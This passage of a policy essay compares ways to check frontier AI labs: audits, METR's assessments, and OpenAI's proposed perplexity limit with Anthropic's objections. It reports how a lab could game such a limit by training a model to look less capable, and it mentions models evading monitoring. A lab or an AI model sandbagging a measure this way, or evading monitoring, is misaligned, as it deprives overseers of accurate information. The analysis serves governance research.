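However, METR depends on the lab for access. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study published in November, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state whether they relied on the removed material. Anthropic said it made the cuts to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. If that was the reason, competition between labs made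 it harder for the public to check an outside assessor's work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this kind of inspection routine. Auditors would see confidential material, interview staff, and check whether a lab's claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. They would also see how the lab divides its computing power, and regular records of this could show whether safety research shrinks when a lab falls behind, which outsiders can now only guess at. Anthropic has started to publish some figures of this kind, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

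Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

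An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties, stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between labs and auditing firms. Auditors would choose their own tests and keep labs from gaming the criteria. Their conclusions would lapse when the underlying assumptions no longer held, which would suit a verdict like METR's. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI models, so they have both relevant experience and a professional interest in the idea.

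An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first such state law. Its value will depend on what standard auditors hold the labs to. If they check only that a lab follows its own safety framework, a lab can pass by writing an undemanding one. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, and an auditor can't easily fail a lab for exceeding a limit it never set.

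### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI's leaders want labs to adopt the same limits. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits that labs would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues for basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Suppose the next three words of a text are ones to which a model had given probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The chance of all three is 1 in 64, the same as guessing correctly three times in a row among four equally likely words. The model's perplexity on this text is therefore 4. A better model might have given the same words 50%, 50% and 25%, for a perplexity of about 2.5, and a model that always knew the next word would score 1. For a text of *N* tokens to which the model gave probabilities *p*, labs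 usually report the logarithm:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the company's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, which are standard, that means perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1 and would next reach 2.0. OpenAI measured this on computer code that it had kept out of training, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains.

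Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed shared limits on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. A lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind, much as a common rule does in Gan's model. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

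Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number, and it has kept improving while many benchmarks became too easy. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than the amount of computing power, because labs now gain so much from using that power more efficiently.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called Pachocki's article valuable, but described three drawbacks of using the measure as a limit.

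Perplexity measures progress only in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not in the reinforcement learning that follows. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on ability, at 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not capture progress outside pretraining.

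The measure is also easy to game. Under a limit, a lab wants its model to look worse than it is, which is usually easier to arrange than making it look better for a leaderboard. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every word with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite.

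A milder version of this trick would work too. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and a lab trains its model to give those tokens a probability of one in a billion instead of 50%. Log-perplexity would rise by about 0.10, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model at 0.70 would appear to be at 0.80, and hardly any user would notice. Auditors who could read the training code would probably catch this. Larsen and colleagues worry more about ambiguity that arises without any intent to deceive, such as when a lab switches to a different training objective or a new way of dividing text into tokens.

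Kaplan's last objection is that labs would move their effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic says that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Holmström and Milgrom's problem of measured and unmeasured work applies here too, but in this case the limit makes the unmeasured work more attractive by discouraging the measured work. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also points out that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would also track what models can do once all their training is finished, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

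A limit would still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that ability has grown about half as fast among open-weights reasoning models with the same perplexity as among the best open-weights models overall. If that held under a limit, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23, with a margin of error from 16 to 34. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to closed labs, which would put far more effort into the remaining methods once pretraining was capped.

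Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its faults, but prefer other ways of slowing down. They expect that auditors would notice flagrant gaming and that labs could improve the rule over time. They worry more that labs would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit later rose, or one lab broke it, models' abilities could jump.

### How the options compare

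| Option | Can a lab game it? | Does it say how much is enough? | Who pays the assessor? | What happens on failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker | Yes, by training on similar scenarios | No | Gray Swan publishes its own tests | Bad publicity |
| AI Safety Index | Partly, by publishing more documents | The grades do, roughly, but the ranks don't | A nonprofit | Bad publicity |
| METR's reviews | With difficulty, though the lab controls access | Yes, as a matter of judgement | Mainly donors | METR publishes its doubts |
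| Independent audits | With difficulty, if auditors choose the tests | Yes, if the standard is demanding | Often the lab | Depends on the law and on customers |
| Perplexity limit | Yes, and cheaply | Yes, once labs agree on a number | Undecided | Undecided |

The options that are hardest to game rely most on the judgement and independence of outsiders. A perplexity limit needs nearly the same auditors, even though it looks more objective, because only someone with access to the training data and code can tell whether the lab has manipulated the number. A promise to keep to the limit also needs rivals to notice quickly when a lab breaks it, as Fudenberg and Koh's model shows, and this is harder when labs can easily distort the measure.

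Penalties are the weakest point of all five. A bad grade embarrasses a lab somewhat, but xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral kept competing after they received an F. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the labs they buy from, which would penalize failure without a new regulator.

### Stopping just inside the limit

A fixed limit can also cause hugging. If labs agreed not to go below a log-perplexity of 0.70, each would have a reason to train to 0.701 and compete on everything else. The rule would make their models more alike in pretraining, even if nobody feared losing their job.

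Staying just under a limit is harmless when the limit includes a good margin. If a bridge can carry 60 tonnes and the posted limit is 20, it doesn't matter that many lorries weigh 19.9. Engineers can set that limit because they know roughly what load would make the bridge fail. Nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous, so nobody can say how much margin a limit of 0.70 would leave. Reinforcement learning could also use up that margin without changing the measured perplexity.

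Limits for individual labs also don't limit the total risk. If a regulator allows each lab a 1% chance of a serious accident per year, and ten labs operate just inside that limit, the chance of at least one serious accident is almost 10% a year, assuming accidents are independent. If all ten stayed at half the limit, it would be about 5%. A regulator that expects labs to hug the limit should therefore base each lab's limit on the total risk society will accept, and tighten it as more labs reach the frontier.
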